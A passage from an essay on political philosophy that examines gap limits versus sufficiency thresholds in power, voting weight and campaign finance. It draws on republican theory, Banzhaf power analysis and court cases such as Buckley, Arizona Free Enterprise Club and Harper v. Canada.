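A limit on the gap also assumes that a smaller gap is better than a larger one. The philosopher Tammy Harel Ben-Shahar has questioned this for positional goods. The size of a lead matters in some competitions, but if any lead is enough to win everything, narrowing the gap without closing it does not help the person behind.

The contest formula from the first section shows the difference. The table gives the chance of winning for a person with 10 units.

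| Rival's holding | r = 1 | r = 20 | The larger holding always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 25% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 48% | 13% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If each party's chance of winning is proportional to its power (r = 1), limiting the gap to three to one raises the weaker party's chance from 9% to 25%. If the more powerful party always wins, the same limit doesn't help, and the weaker party needs strict equality or a different kind of contest.

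Even then, the size of the gap can matter over time. Suppose she and her rival bid at a series of auctions, and the winner pays just over the loser's bid. A rival with 100 units can outbid her 10 units nine times before he has too little left. With 30 units he can do it twice, and with 11 only once. A limit of three to one does not help her at the first auction, but it lets her win the third rather than the tenth. This advantage disappears if the rival's income replaces what he spends.

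Domination differs again because protection against it can fail all at once, like the town wall in the first section. Cutting a landlord's share of the town's flats from all to nine tenths may let a tenant speak her mind, while cutting it from a tenth to a twentieth may change nothing. A gap limit set without considering where protection fails could be too loose to help or stricter than necessary.

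### Relating as "sufficients"

Some philosophers accept that relationships matter but deny that they must be equal. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has described a relational form of sufficientarianism, on which everyone must have high enough standing. Bengtson and Nielsen develop it into a theory that places the threshold at the dignity of a person. On their view, people must recognise one another as persons, take that into account when deciding how to act, and accept that other lives matter as much as their own. Above this threshold, differences in social standing need not be unjust.

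One thought experiment compares two societies. In the first, everybody treats everybody, themselves included, as an undignified beast. In the second, everyone respects everyone else's dignity, but educated people exclude the less educated from their circles and beautiful people pity plain people. The first society is more equal, yet the second seems better. A relational egalitarian who agrees has to add an absolute minimum of respect to the ideal of equality.

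Bengtson and Nielsen distinguish three versions of the theory:

- On the strict version, relational inequality above the threshold is never unjust.
- On the shift version, it can be unjust, but our reasons to object change in weight at the threshold.
- On the "spheric" version, what counts as sufficient standing varies by context. Citizens may have to treat one another as equals when they deliberate and vote, while a novice in a laboratory can defer to an expert.

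They favour a mixture of the last two, partly because Scheffler's standard suits a marriage better than relations among millions of strangers, and partly because some unequal relationships, such as that between a teacher and a student, seem perfectly just.

This is plausible for esteem but harder to apply to power. An employer may respect her staff's dignity and still be able to dismiss any of them for a remark about politics. If respecting their dignity is compatible with keeping that power, relational sufficiency does not protect the staff if her mood changes. If it requires her to give the power up, relational sufficiency now includes the republican standard. Bengtson and Nielsen also say that increasing the numerical distance between two people makes little sense in relational terms. That is true of contempt, which nobody measures in units, but an employer who can dismiss everyone in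 town has more power than one who can dismiss ten people.

Harting, in *Distributive sufficiency, inequality-blindness and disrespectful treatment*, asks how a sufficientarian view of shares could accommodate these concerns. One strategy, "internalising", makes them part of the theory, for example by treating respectful relations as something people need enough of. Another, "externalising", treats them as a separate requirement alongside the theory of shares. Harting argues that the standard versions of both strategies fail and defends a hybrid view of justice.

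Each strategy has a drawback when applied to power. Axelsen and Nielsen follow the first strategy when they list respectful social relations among the central areas of life. But to satisfy a relational egalitarian, they would have to say that nobody has enough standing while anyone else is her superior, which would make "enough" mean "equal". A sufficientarian who follows the second strategy can keep the negative thesis for shares of money or welfare, but has to accept limits on some gaps in power for reasons unrelated to sufficiency.

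### Can anyone protect people without dominating them?

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible, because any group strong enough to protect people is strong enough to dominate them. On the republican view, the state protects citizens from one another, and the people protect each citizen from the state by being ready to protest, disobey or, as a last resort, revolt. No individual can do this alone, so the people must hold this power jointly. But people who could join forces against a government could also join forces against any one person. If a group can have power before it organises, everyone is dominated by their neighbours, but if it cannot, nobody controls the state and the state dominates everyone.

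Simpson supports the argument with the example of a slave who has three masters, any two of whom can overpower him. In the first case, one master wants to attack and the other two refuse to help, so the slave depends on their refusal. In the second case, all three are benevolent. He thinks the slave is still unfree, since only the masters' goodwill protects him and he would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Simpson also gives a more realistic example, in which a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he can deal with one attacker but not with several. If the villagers come to reject the caste system, he can draw water without fear, but only their convictions have changed.

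The argument also counts against the claim that a gap limit protects people, because even strict equality between individuals does not stop a group from overpowering one person. If a hundred people have ten units of power each and ninety-nine of them turn on the other, that person's chance of winning under the contest formula with r = 1 is 1%.

Pettit replies that a group which might form does not yet dominate anyone. The hostile customers of a café dominate a visitor if each knows that the others would back him up in driving the visitor out. If they don't know this, domination is only a possibility. Pettit also denies that the people who check a government can do whatever they like together. They are a team with a few ready plans, such as voting, protesting and going to court, none of which is for attacking a particular citizen. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following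 the rules of the road, but this does not enable them to attack cyclists together.

Kolodny objects that the people could stop restraining the state and let it do the attacking. Pettit answers that having a plan to check the state does not give them a plan to stop checking it.

This refutes the claim that every imaginable crowd already dominates everyone. It is less convincing about the village well, because a lynch mob needs very little planning. The reformed villagers do not expect one another to support an attack because they have given up caste, so the man's safety still depends on what his neighbours believe. Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, including a widespread moral willingness to leave others alone.

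A limit on the gap can still reduce how much goodwill a person needs from others. Suppose each master independently has a 10% chance of turning hostile in a given year. A slave with one all-powerful master has a 10% chance of being attacked that year, while a slave with three masters, at least two of whom must act together, has a 2.8% chance. Strict republicans would call both slaves unfree, but anyone who cares about the likelihood of interference has a reason to prefer the second arrangement. The advantage shrinks if hostility spreads from one master to another, as it does in a mob.

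### Who enforces the limit?

A gap limit also needs an enforcer stronger than the parties it restrains. In the second imaginary world from the first section, most residents have 20 units of power and a small group has 10,000 each. With r = 1, an enforcer needs nine times a party's holding to have a 90% chance of winning. To restrain one member of the small group, it therefore needs 90,000 units, or 4,500 times what an ordinary resident has. If a gap limit of nine to one holds the strongest private party to 180 units, the enforcer needs only 1,620.

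The limit thus makes a weaker enforcer possible, but that enforcer still has 81 times as much power as an ordinary resident. Nobody can apply the nine-to-one rule to the enforcer without creating an even stronger enforcer. Relational egalitarians therefore have to explain why this gap is acceptable.

According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only individuals can be superiors, so the danger lies in the officials. Their power does not make them superiors if impersonal reasons justify it, they use it only for those reasons, their decisions bind them too, citizens have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and officials answer to citizens. Pettit observes that officials might meet these conditions voluntarily, which seems to be enough for Kolodny. A republican would regard such officials as kindly masters.

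Pettit wants the people to impose the conditions through a constitution. It would let citizens leave the country, make the state apply general laws through independent courts, and let people choose and challenge those who govern. He judges the result by a "tough-luck test". If the government builds a prison near someone's house, she should have good reason to think that the decision was bad luck and did not depend on officials' hostility towards her. He offers this sketch to show that the idea is coherent, and does not claim to have shown that such institutions are feasible.

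If controls of this kind can make the state's enormous advantage acceptable, they can sometimes do the same for a private party's. A water company may be far stronger than any of its customers, but it can't keep a critic cut off if a court will order it to reconnect him. That protection lasts only while the company can't bribe or intimidate the court. The case for limiting a private party's lead is therefore much stronger when that party has the means to defeat the institutions that control it.

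## Votes: whether only an equal share is enough

In 1960 Jefferson County, Alabama, had more than 600,000 residents, nearly a fifth of the state's population, and elected one of its 35 state senators. Lowndes County, with about 15,000 residents, also elected one, which gave it about forty times as much representation per resident. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court ruled that both houses of a state legislature must represent districts of roughly equal population, a principle Americans call "one person, one vote". Britain departed from the principle more openly by giving some university graduates and business owners a second vote until Parliament ended plural voting in 1948.

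*Reynolds Reconsidered* (2011) notes that few people today defend malapportionment, which means giving districts very different numbers of people per representative. But people can object to it for different reasons. Political egalitarians think everyone should have an equal say, while defenders of political sufficiency think everyone should have enough of a say. Defenders of sufficiency have to explain why "enough" should be exactly one vote each.

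Wodak (2025), in *Malapportionment*, describes even the American rule as a principle of rough rather than exact equality. Its effect also depends on whom the state counts. Suppose two districts have 100,000 residents each, but one has 80,000 eligible voters and the other, where many children and immigrants live, has 40,000. The residents have equal representation, but each vote in the second district counts twice as much. Fishkin (2012), in *Weightless Votes*, says that disputes over whom to count may force courts to decide which kind of political equality the principle protects.

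### Why one vote may be too little

A sufficientarian can easily explain why denying women the vote is unjust, because someone with no vote is below the threshold wherever it lies. It is harder to explain why a person with one vote has too little when others have two. Bengtson and Nielsen (2026), in *Having enough of a say*, answer that political influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have. A person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but "low-born" if everyone else has two.

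Bengtson and Nielsen argue that an unequal say necessarily leaves someone with an insufficient say. They give the example of two people sharing a cake. If one takes more than half, the other gets less than half, but only because the cake is limited, and a second cake could give both of them plenty. If they vote on how to divide the cake and one has more votes, she decides alone. It then makes little difference whether the other has 49% of the votes or 1%, and giving both of them more votes would not help.

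They add that giving some people a second vote signals to the rest that they are lesser citizens. They also count informal influence as part of a person's say, so having enough say may require a roughly equal distribution of money as well as votes.

The cake example works because there are only two voters, so any lead gives complete control. But if three voters have 40, 30 and 30 votes and need 51 to win, any two can outvote the third, so the person with 40 has no advantage. The conclusion therefore does not hold for unequal votes, though it may hold for unequal influence.

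### One extra vote among five million

Bengtson and Nielsen then consider a case they call Random Democracy, in which one randomly chosen person in a country of five million voters has two votes and everyone else has one. It is hard to believe that the others now have too little say, so only an egalitarian seems able to object.

Their reply is conditional: if political equality requires one vote each, so does political sufficiency. They support it by asking why an equal say might matter, and consider three common answers:

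- **People need votes to protect their interests.** Either the extra vote is too small an advantage to make their opportunities relevantly unequal, or it also leaves the others with too little opportunity.
- **Votes make people self-governing.** Either one vote among millions makes no difference to this, or the extra vote leaves the others with too little self-government.
- **Equal votes are part of relating as equals.** Either the extra vote is too weak to create a hierarchy, or it also pushes the others below the standing that everyone should have.

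The egalitarian and the sufficientarian therefore both object to the extra vote, or neither does.

If everyone has one vote and is equally likely to vote either way, each person has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of deciding the election. A second vote raises Random's chance to about 1 in 1,400 and reduces everyone else's by about two parts in ten million. Real chances are usually much lower, because few elections are so close, but Random's would still be about twice anyone else's.

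An egalitarian can object to that ratio. But a sufficientarian who thought that 1 in 2,800 was enough before Random got his second vote can hardly say that it is too little afterwards, unless "enough" means "no less than anyone else". Bengtson and Nielsen expect the complaint that their argument is too easy, and reply that it only seems so to people who already give equality precedence. However, someone can accept that votes are positional and still point out that the other votes have lost almost none of their value here.

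The argument is more persuasive as an objection to both views. If one vote among millions does little to protect anyone's interests or make anyone self-governing, an egalitarian can't object to Random's second vote on those grounds either. *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* (2022) similarly argues that the reasons behind the most prominent views on democratic inclusion don't robustly justify equal votes.

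If the conditional argument succeeds, the same unequal votes are objectionable on both views, which differ only in their explanations of why. Bengtson and Nielsen therefore need further reasons to prefer sufficiency.

### Ranking the alternatives

They compare the two views in five cases:

| Case | Who has votes | Is everyone's say equal? | Does everyone have enough, according to Bengtson and Nielsen? |
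|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Yes | No |
| All | Everyone has one | Yes | Yes |
| Random+ | Random has two, the others one each | No | Unclear |
| Random– | Random has one, the others two each | No | Random probably does not |
| Dictator | One person has one, the others none | No | Only the dictator does |

All seems better than None, but someone who cares only about equality must call them equally good. An egalitarian can reply that people should have a say and that it should be equal. Bengtson and Nielsen think this adds a sufficientarian element to the theory. Another possible reply is that None is neutral, much as a person without children is neither a good parent nor a bad one. Bengtson and Nielsen answer that the childless person has no child to treat badly, whereas the people without a vote exist, and their lack of a vote is bad.

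Adrian Blau, whose classification of rules appeared in the first section, recommends that egalitarians also adopt a floor. They can then prefer All to None and still object to unequal votes above the floor.

The comparison between Random+ and Random– is a problem for Bengtson and Nielsen's own theory. They find Random– worse because one person in it probably has too little say, while it is unclear whether anyone does in Random+. But if an unequal say always left the people with less below the threshold, Random+ would leave 4,999,999 people with too little and Random– only one, so a sufficientarian who counted those people would prefer Random–. To rank the cases as they do, Bengtson and Nielsen need a threshold that people can still meet when someone else has an extra vote, so it cannot require exactly one vote each.

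An egalitarian could also explain why Random– is worse than Random+. In Random–, the person with the least say has less than everyone else, whereas in Random+ those with the least have less than only one person. Bengtson and Nielsen object that counting how many people have more say would rank Dictator and Random+ as equally good, since in both only one person stands above the rest. But an egalitarian can also consider the size of the gap. In Random+, Random has about twice as much chance as anyone else of deciding the election, while a dictator decides everything. Limiting the gap to two to one would permit Random+ and forbid Dictator.

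The views do differ when an electorate with equal votes grows. If the country expands to 500 million voters, each voter's chance of deciding the result falls to about 1 in 28,000. An egalitarian has no complaint, but a sufficientarian may think that nobody has enough of a say any more. Bengtson and Nielsen accept that there may be a limit on the size of a justifiable electorate.

Their last reason is that sufficientarianism is the simpler theory. If a country excludes women from politics, a sufficientarian can say that the women lack an effective opportunity to influence decisions that affect their lives. An egalitarian must also explain why that opportunity should be equal when food need not be. If she answers that influence is positional, she seems to care about what a smaller share does to people in absolute terms. In *Sufficiency on Political Inequality*, on Justice Everywhere, Nielsen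 similarly argues that inequality in general matters only when it involves some deficiency, such as poverty or social exclusion. In a comment, Pierre-Etienne Vandamme replies that some people object to inequality in itself, even if they struggle to justify this. No published reply to the paper on voting seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Unequal votes that leave people with enough

According to Blau, unequal votes do not always leave someone with too little influence. He thinks democratic theorists often overlook this because, in their examples, the people who have less than others also have almost nothing.

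Blau's main target is the American philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that people excluded from public debate can see that others do not take their interests seriously, and may infer that others think they have lower moral standing. Christiano concludes that justice demands equal respect for each person's judgement. Blau points out that the people in this argument get no hearing at all, so it shows only that everyone should get one. To support equality, Christiano would have to show that people also suffer a serious loss when others listen to them but give their views less weight.

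Blau doubts that unequal votes always damage self-respect. Britain's electoral system gives some votes more influence than others, and he says that theorists like himself criticise this without any deep loss of self-respect. This is weak evidence about other citizens, since a professor has other sources of status and ways of getting a hearing, but it is enough to refute the claim that inequality always does this damage. Blau suggests that egalitarians would do better to defend equality as right in itself.

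The voters of Jefferson County, Alabama, could elect a state senator and vote for governor, so they were not excluded, but they had good grounds to say they had too little influence. Counties with about a quarter of the state's population could elect a majority of the senate. The legislature had not redrawn the districts since 1901, and the legislators who could have changed the system owed their seats to it.

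Another test is Axelsen and Nielsen's society of plebs, who have one vote each, and aristocrats, who have two. They think that the plebs are under duress and so have less than enough. Blau replies that this may not be so if there are very few aristocrats. Each aristocrat always has twice as many votes as a pleb, but the aristocrats' combined share depends on how many of them there are. If they are 1% of the population, they cast about 2% of the votes, and if they are 10%, they cast about 18%. Once they are more than a third, they cast a majority and can win every election by voting together.

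So a limit on the gap between individual votes does not by itself protect the plebs. A limit of two to one keeps a small aristocracy from ruling, since aristocrats who made up 1% of voters would need 100 votes each to have a majority, but it does not stop a large aristocracy.

Even if a few aristocrats harm no one, they may wrong the plebs by having a higher legal rank. Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, reports that Anderson and Kolodny object to unequal voting weights because such weights would make people's relations unequal. This objection is stronger when extra votes go to people of noble birth than when they go to someone picked by lot, because winning a lottery does not imply that someone is a better sort of person.

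Others have defended unequal votes as a way to get better decisions. John Stuart Mill thought it unjust to deny anyone a voice, but proposed extra votes for better-educated people. On his view, each person's opinion should count "at its worth, though not more than its worth". Estlund's *One Person, at Least One Vote?* shows that John Rawls also thought unequal votes might be just in principle, if people with fewer votes would accept them in return for better protection of their other liberties. He compared these people to passengers on a ship, who may be safer if they leave the steering to someone else. Neither Mill nor Rawls wanted to give extra votes to the rich.

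On this view, a society mainly guarantees security, and votes are a means to it. But if the people with extra votes can pass laws by themselves, they can later repeal the protections that persuaded everyone else to accept the arrangement. Everyone else then depends on their goodwill, as the slave depends on the kindly master. A constitution that the favoured voters cannot amend alone would reduce this danger.

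### Forty-nine votes with the power of one

The number of votes a party holds can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three parties on a council, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. In the 1960s the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a party's power in such cases by counting the winning coalitions that would lose if that party left.

The winning coalitions here are A with B, A with C, and all three together. All of them need A. Only the coalition of A and B needs B, and only the coalition of A and C needs C, because when all three vote together either B or C can leave without defeating the motion. Power therefore divides 3:1:1 among A, B and C, so B has no more power than C despite having 49 times as many votes.

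The next table gives B a fixed 48 votes while A gains votes at C's expense.

| A's votes | B's votes | C's votes | Power (A:B:C) | B's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 48 | 3 | 1:1:1 | One third |
| 50 | 48 | 2 | 3:1:1 | One fifth |
| 51 | 48 | 1 | 1:0:0 | None |

When A gains two votes, B loses all its power, even though B still has 48 votes. A guaranteed minimum of 48 votes can therefore leave a voter with a third of the power or with none.

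A limit on the ratio of votes would not reliably protect B either. In the last row, A has only about 6% more votes than B and decides everything. In the earlier example of 40, 30 and 30 votes, the largest holder has a third more votes than each of the others but no more power. B would do better with a ceiling of 49 votes on any party, as long as no two parties act as one. Another remedy is to change the number of votes needed to win, for example to 67. A and B must then agree before any motion can pass, so they have equal power and C has none. But B can only block A's proposals, and can't pass its own without A.

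The same method gives an odd result for Random–, where Random has one vote and everyone else has two. This assumes that people with two votes cast both the same way. In a country of four people, there are seven votes, and four are enough to win. Any two of the others can win together, but Random and one other person have only three votes, so Random has no power. In a country of three people, there are five votes, and three are enough to win, so any two people can win together and Random has as much power as anyone else.

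Random's vote therefore matters only if the others can split evenly. In an electorate of five million, the other 4,999,999 voters can't, so Random's vote can never decide the election. Bengtson and Nielsen could use this result to support their judgement that Random has too little say. But if one more person with two votes joined the electorate, Random would have as much power as everyone else.

### Equal votes and little influence

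Banzhaf's measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but some groups nearly always vote together. Suppose a town has 60 Blues and 40 Greens, who disagree about which language the schools should use. Everyone has one vote and the same power by Banzhaf's measure, yet the Greens lose every time. They would still lose if the split were 51 to 49, so narrowing the gap does not help the Greens until the groups are the same size.

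A group in this position is a persistent minority. In an earlier version of their example, Bengtson and Nielsen give the second vote to Little, the only member of such a minority. They suspect that he still doesn't have enough say, because the other 4,999,999 people can always outvote him, and they explain that what matters is influence, not votes as such.

This is plausible, but it weakens their case for giving each person one vote. If people need enough influence, equal votes may give a persistent minority too little, and its members might have a claim to extra votes or some other protection. An egalitarian who wants everyone to have equal influence can make the same objection.

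American law protects the equality of votes more firmly than it protects minority voters. Hayden criticises the Supreme Court in *The Supreme Court and Voting Rights* for strictly enforcing equal district populations while abandoning its responsibility to protect minority voters. A state could make its districts exactly equal in population and still draw every one so that the same group loses.

Different voting rules can help a minority win seats without giving anyone extra votes. Suppose the town elects five councillors, and each resident has five votes. If residents can give each candidate only one vote, five Blue candidates get 60 votes each and win every seat. Under cumulative voting, which the legal scholar Lani Guinier favoured, residents may give several votes to one candidate. The Greens have 200 votes and can give two candidates 100 each. The Blues have 300, so they can't give four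 candidates more than 75 each, and the Greens are sure of two seats.

With two councillors out of five, the Greens get a hearing and can bargain with the Blues, though they still lose if the Blues always vote together. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes representation in proportion to a minority's size from a threshold number of representatives needed to express the group's views effectively. A very small minority might need more than its proportional share to reach that threshold.

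Neither kind of representation guarantees that a minority will ever win, and a minority of 1% can hardly claim a right to win half the votes. For some decisions, the Greens may need a right that does not depend on winning. If the constitution lets them run their own schools in their own language, that right can protect them equally well whether the Blues are 60% of the town or 90%. But it stops protecting them if the Blues gain enough votes to amend the constitution or enough influence over the judges who enforce it.

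## Campaign money: public funding floors and spending ceilings

People with equal votes can still have unequal means of winning other people's votes. Candidates need money for staff, leaflets and advertising, and anyone rich enough can pay for advertisements for or against them. Governments have responded with public funding floors, for candidates or for the citizens who support them, and with spending ceilings. Both are amounts of campaign money, which allows an unusually direct comparison between them.

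### Rawls and the fair value of political liberties

John Rawls distinguished having a liberty from what that liberty is worth to the person who has it. Two citizens may have the same right to stand for office even if only one can afford to campaign. Rawls accepted such differences in worth for most liberties, so long as economic inequalities benefit the worst off. But he held that the political liberties must have what he called their fair value. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he wrote that their worth to all citizens must be "approximately equal, or at least sufficiently equal", so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence decisions.

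Rawls reasoned that the political process has limited space, so people with greater means can crowd out the rest. This treats political influence as a positional good. But "approximately equal" and "sufficiently equal" are different standards. *Political Quality* (Estlund 2000) suggests that Rawls may have written "fair" instead of "equal" because equality was not the point. Estlund sees the difficulty as finding a standard between equal legal rights and strictly equal influence. If opportunity can still be fair with a gap of two to one but not a thousand to one, fair value works as a limit on the gap.

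### Funding every candidate and capping nobody

Charles Beitz, in *Political Equality* (1989), and Joshua Cohen, in a 1996 essay on deliberative democracy, argued that a state should guarantee every candidate an adequate amount of money without limiting what anyone spends. Their position applies political sufficiency to campaigns.

The proposal works best if campaign money mainly informs voters. Suppose a campaign that spends x units reaches a share 1 − e^(−x/10) of them. Ten units reach 63% of voters, 30 units reach 95%, and 1,000 units reach practically everyone. A candidate guaranteed 30 units is then five percentage points behind a rival with 1,000, and the rival can't noticeably widen that gap by spending more.

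If money mainly helps a campaign to drown out its rival, the contest formula from the first section is a better guide. With r = 1, the same 30 units give the candidate a 3% chance of winning against an opponent with 1,000. Real campaigns use money both to introduce a candidate and to drown out her rival. An unknown newcomer gains a great deal from her first leaflet, but once voters know both candidates, most of the remaining money goes on repetition and attack. A flat floor therefore protects a candidate's ability to introduce herself much better than her ability to answer a richer opponent.

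### Could unequal money improve the debate?

Estlund rejects the view that justice requires everyone to have equal influence available. He argues that a society should accept some inequality in political input, such as time and money, if allowing it increases the total input and so leads to better-informed decisions. He does not assume that the rich are wiser than others.

Estlund's example starts with $1 million of campaign money in equal shares. He then lets people buy vouchers to spend on campaigns, with each voucher costing 75% more than the one before. One voucher costs $50, and five cost about $1,028 in total. If 2,000 people buy one voucher, another 2,000 buy two, and so on up to five, the sales add about $4.1 million, bringing the total to about $5.1 million. Estlund intends every position in the distribution, including the lowest, to have more input than under equal shares.

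The rising price also limits the gap between buyers. In the example, the largest buyers have five times as many vouchers as the smallest. At the same rate of increase, the twentieth voucher alone would cost about $2.1 million. Estlund's plan therefore gives little support to a system in which the thousandth advertisement costs a donor no more than the first.

His model of debate also doesn't favour unlimited spending. He assumes that, if inequality stays constant, each extra unit of input closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to infallible decisions. If the fraction is 10% and a society starts halfway there, the first extra unit adds five percentage points and the twentieth adds 0.7. By then, a small increase in inequality might do more harm than the extra unit does good.

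Estlund also gives a simpler case, in which two sides can debate for 50 and 60 minutes or for two minutes each. Most people would choose the longer, unequal debate. Blau replies that the problem with two minutes is that it is too short to discuss a complex issue. If the alternative were 40 minutes each, most people would choose equality, even if the debate were slightly worse. The case counts against equality when the equal shares are too small, and an egalitarian can avoid this objection by adding a floor.

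Blau exempts the voucher plan from this criticism, because it could improve on equal shares that were already adequate. He instead faults the plan for not guaranteeing any candidate money, since citizens may give all their vouchers to her opponents.

### What American courts allow

In 1974 the US Congress limited both what people could give to candidates and what candidates and their supporters could spend. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on contributions as a protection against corruption but struck down the limits on spending. It called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". The Court also permitted public funding for presidential candidates who agreed to a spending ceiling.

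The Court reasoned that nearly every way of reaching a mass audience costs money, so a limit on spending is a limit on speech. By the same reasoning, a candidate without money has little effective speech, which is a good argument for a public funding floor. But the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to restrict speech, does not require it to fund speech.

In 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed companies to spend as much as they like on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on the same condition, soon followed.

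Arizona had a funding floor that rose with the opponent's spending. A candidate who accepted public funding received an initial grant. If a privately funded opponent and his outside supporters spent more than the amount of that grant, the state gave her about 94 cents for each additional dollar they spent, until she had three times the initial grant. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) describes the purpose as equalising spending between politicians.

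The table compares this design with a flat grant and a ceiling, using the contest formula with r = 1. The initial grant is 10 units, and the matching row leaves out Arizona's small deduction.

| Rules | Rival wants to spend 10 | 30 | 90 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grant of 10 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Grant matches the rival, up to 30 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| Flat grant of 10, ceiling of 30 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
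| Matching grant and ceiling of 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Matching keeps the candidates level until the rival spends more than 30 units, after which his advantage grows again. If a state removed the upper limit on matching, the richest candidate would decide how much public money the state spends.

In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the matching payments 5–4 but left the initial grants in place. The majority held that the payments burdened a privately funded candidate's speech, because each dollar the candidate spent triggered a payment to every publicly funded opponent. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the scheme restricted nobody and produced more speech.

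Arizona narrowed the gap only by giving money to the poorer candidate, yet the majority treated this as a penalty on the richer one. Kagan's description fits the payments better, since the richer candidate could still say everything he had planned to say and lost only part of his lead in funding. Whether that loss burdens his speech depends on whether he was entitled to the lead, which egalitarians and their critics dispute.

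The Supreme Court most recently removed a spending ceiling on 30 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* that federal limits on how much a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates were unconstitutional. The limit for a national committee had ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate race, depending on the state, and had been up to $130,600 for a House race.

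Under Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, Congress may restrict spending only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, the direct exchange of money for an official act, or its appearance. It may not do so to level the electoral playing field or to prevent donors from gaining influence over officials or access to them. Fair value is about influence, so Congress cannot pursue it by restricting spending under this doctrine.

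The plaintiffs had argued that parties had lost power relative to outside groups, which faced no ceiling. That complaint is reasonable when a ceiling covers only some of the competitors. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) predicts that the ruling will shift spending power towards the national parties. Limits on individual contributions to candidates and parties remain.

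### Seattle's democracy vouchers

Flat funding floors are still lawful in the United States, and Seattle has tried an unusual one. Since 2017 the city has sent eligible residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Candidates who take vouchers accept limits on contributions and spending. The city can lift a candidate's spending limit if an opponent and his outside supporters together spend more than that limit. This also responds to the rival's spending, but it lets the candidate raise more money herself instead of giving her more public funds.

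About 20,000 residents, roughly 4% of those eligible, used their vouchers in 2017, and about 38,000 did in 2019. Brian McCabe and Jennifer Heerwig compared the 2017 voucher users with cash donors and with all registered voters. People on low and moderate incomes made up a larger share of voucher users than of cash donors, but voucher users were still richer, older and more often white than registered voters. Everyone received the same $100 of campaign money, but people who were already engaged in politics were more likely to spend it.

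Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen, in *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (2022), estimated the effect of Seattle's vouchers by comparing the city with others in Washington and California before and after the vouchers began. They attribute a 53% rise in total contributions and a 350% rise in the number of donors to the programme, with most of the new donors giving less than $200. The number of candidates rose by 86%, and incumbents did worse. This comparison helps separate the vouchers' effects from trends that affected all the cities. But only Seattle had vouchers, and it had also recently begun electing most of its council by district, which could itself have attracted candidates.

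The vouchers did not limit spending by outside groups. In 2019 Seattle-based Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a political committee run by the local chamber of commerce. That equals the full vouchers of 15,000 residents, or ten times what a candidate for a district council seat could spend under the programme. The committee backed a candidate in each of the seven council races, and only two won. Several opponents made Amazon's money a campaign issue, so the spending may have lost the committee's candidates votes.

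### Countries with ceilings

Canada's Supreme Court has taken nearly the opposite view from the US Supreme Court. Stephen Harper, who later became prime minister, challenged a federal law that limited outside groups' spending during an election campaign to $3,000 in any one district and $150,000 nationally. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), six of nine judges upheld the limits. The majority endorsed an egalitarian model of elections, in which the state may stop the wealthy from dominating debate so that voters can hear all sides.

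The majority also accepted that spending limits must leave people at least able to inform voters, and thought these limits allowed a modest campaign. The dissenters answered that the limits almost amounted to a ban, because $150,000 would not buy a full-page advertisement in each of the country's major newspapers. Their strongest objection, that the ceiling was too low to leave people enough of a voice, was therefore a sufficientarian one.

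The European Court of Human Rights had already upheld an objection of this kind in *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998). British law barred anyone but a candidate from spending more than £5 to promote or oppose candidates in a constituency, and Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, was prosecuted for distributing leaflets about candidates' positions. The Court found that such a low limit violated her freedom of expression, and Britain then raised it to £500.

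A ceiling can also widen a gap if it covers only one side. Ontario limited outside groups' spending to $600,000 over the twelve months before an election campaign, but limited political parties' spending only for the last six. In 2025 Canada's Supreme Court struck down the restriction on outside groups by five votes to four, because it let parties drown out those groups.

The four systems below combine floors and ceilings differently.

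| Election | Public support | Limit on spending |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | None for candidates | None |
| Canadian Parliament | Partial refunds for parties and candidates with enough votes | On parties, candidates and outside groups |
| UK House of Commons | Free broadcasts for larger parties | On parties, candidates and outside groups |
| French presidency | Partial refunds, much larger for candidates with at least 5% of the vote | On candidates |

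A refund is a weak floor for a newcomer, because she has to borrow the money first and gets little or nothing back if she does badly. Seattle's vouchers are better in this respect because they arrive before the vote.

Two studies found that spending ceilings reduce incumbents' advantage. Critics argue that ceilings protect incumbents, because voters already know the incumbent and a challenger may have to outspend him to catch up, which a ceiling would prevent. In *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, Alexander Fouirnaies (2021) used data on over 70,000 candidates for the British House of Commons between 1885 and 2019. Reforms had changed the ceiling in some constituencies and not others. Where it rose, campaigns became more expensive, fewer candidates stood and incumbents gained a larger advantage.

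Eric Avis and colleagues studied the spending ceilings that Brazil introduced for mayoral elections in 2016. The formula for the ceilings had a kink, which let the researchers separate the effect of a stricter limit from other differences between towns. Under stricter limits, more candidates ran, the candidates were less wealthy, and fewer incumbents were re-elected. Education and health services did not measurably improve in the short run. Together the studies suggest that incumbents usually raise money more easily than challengers, so a ceiling reduces their spending more. They don't rule out that a very low ceiling would protect incumbents, as the critics fear.

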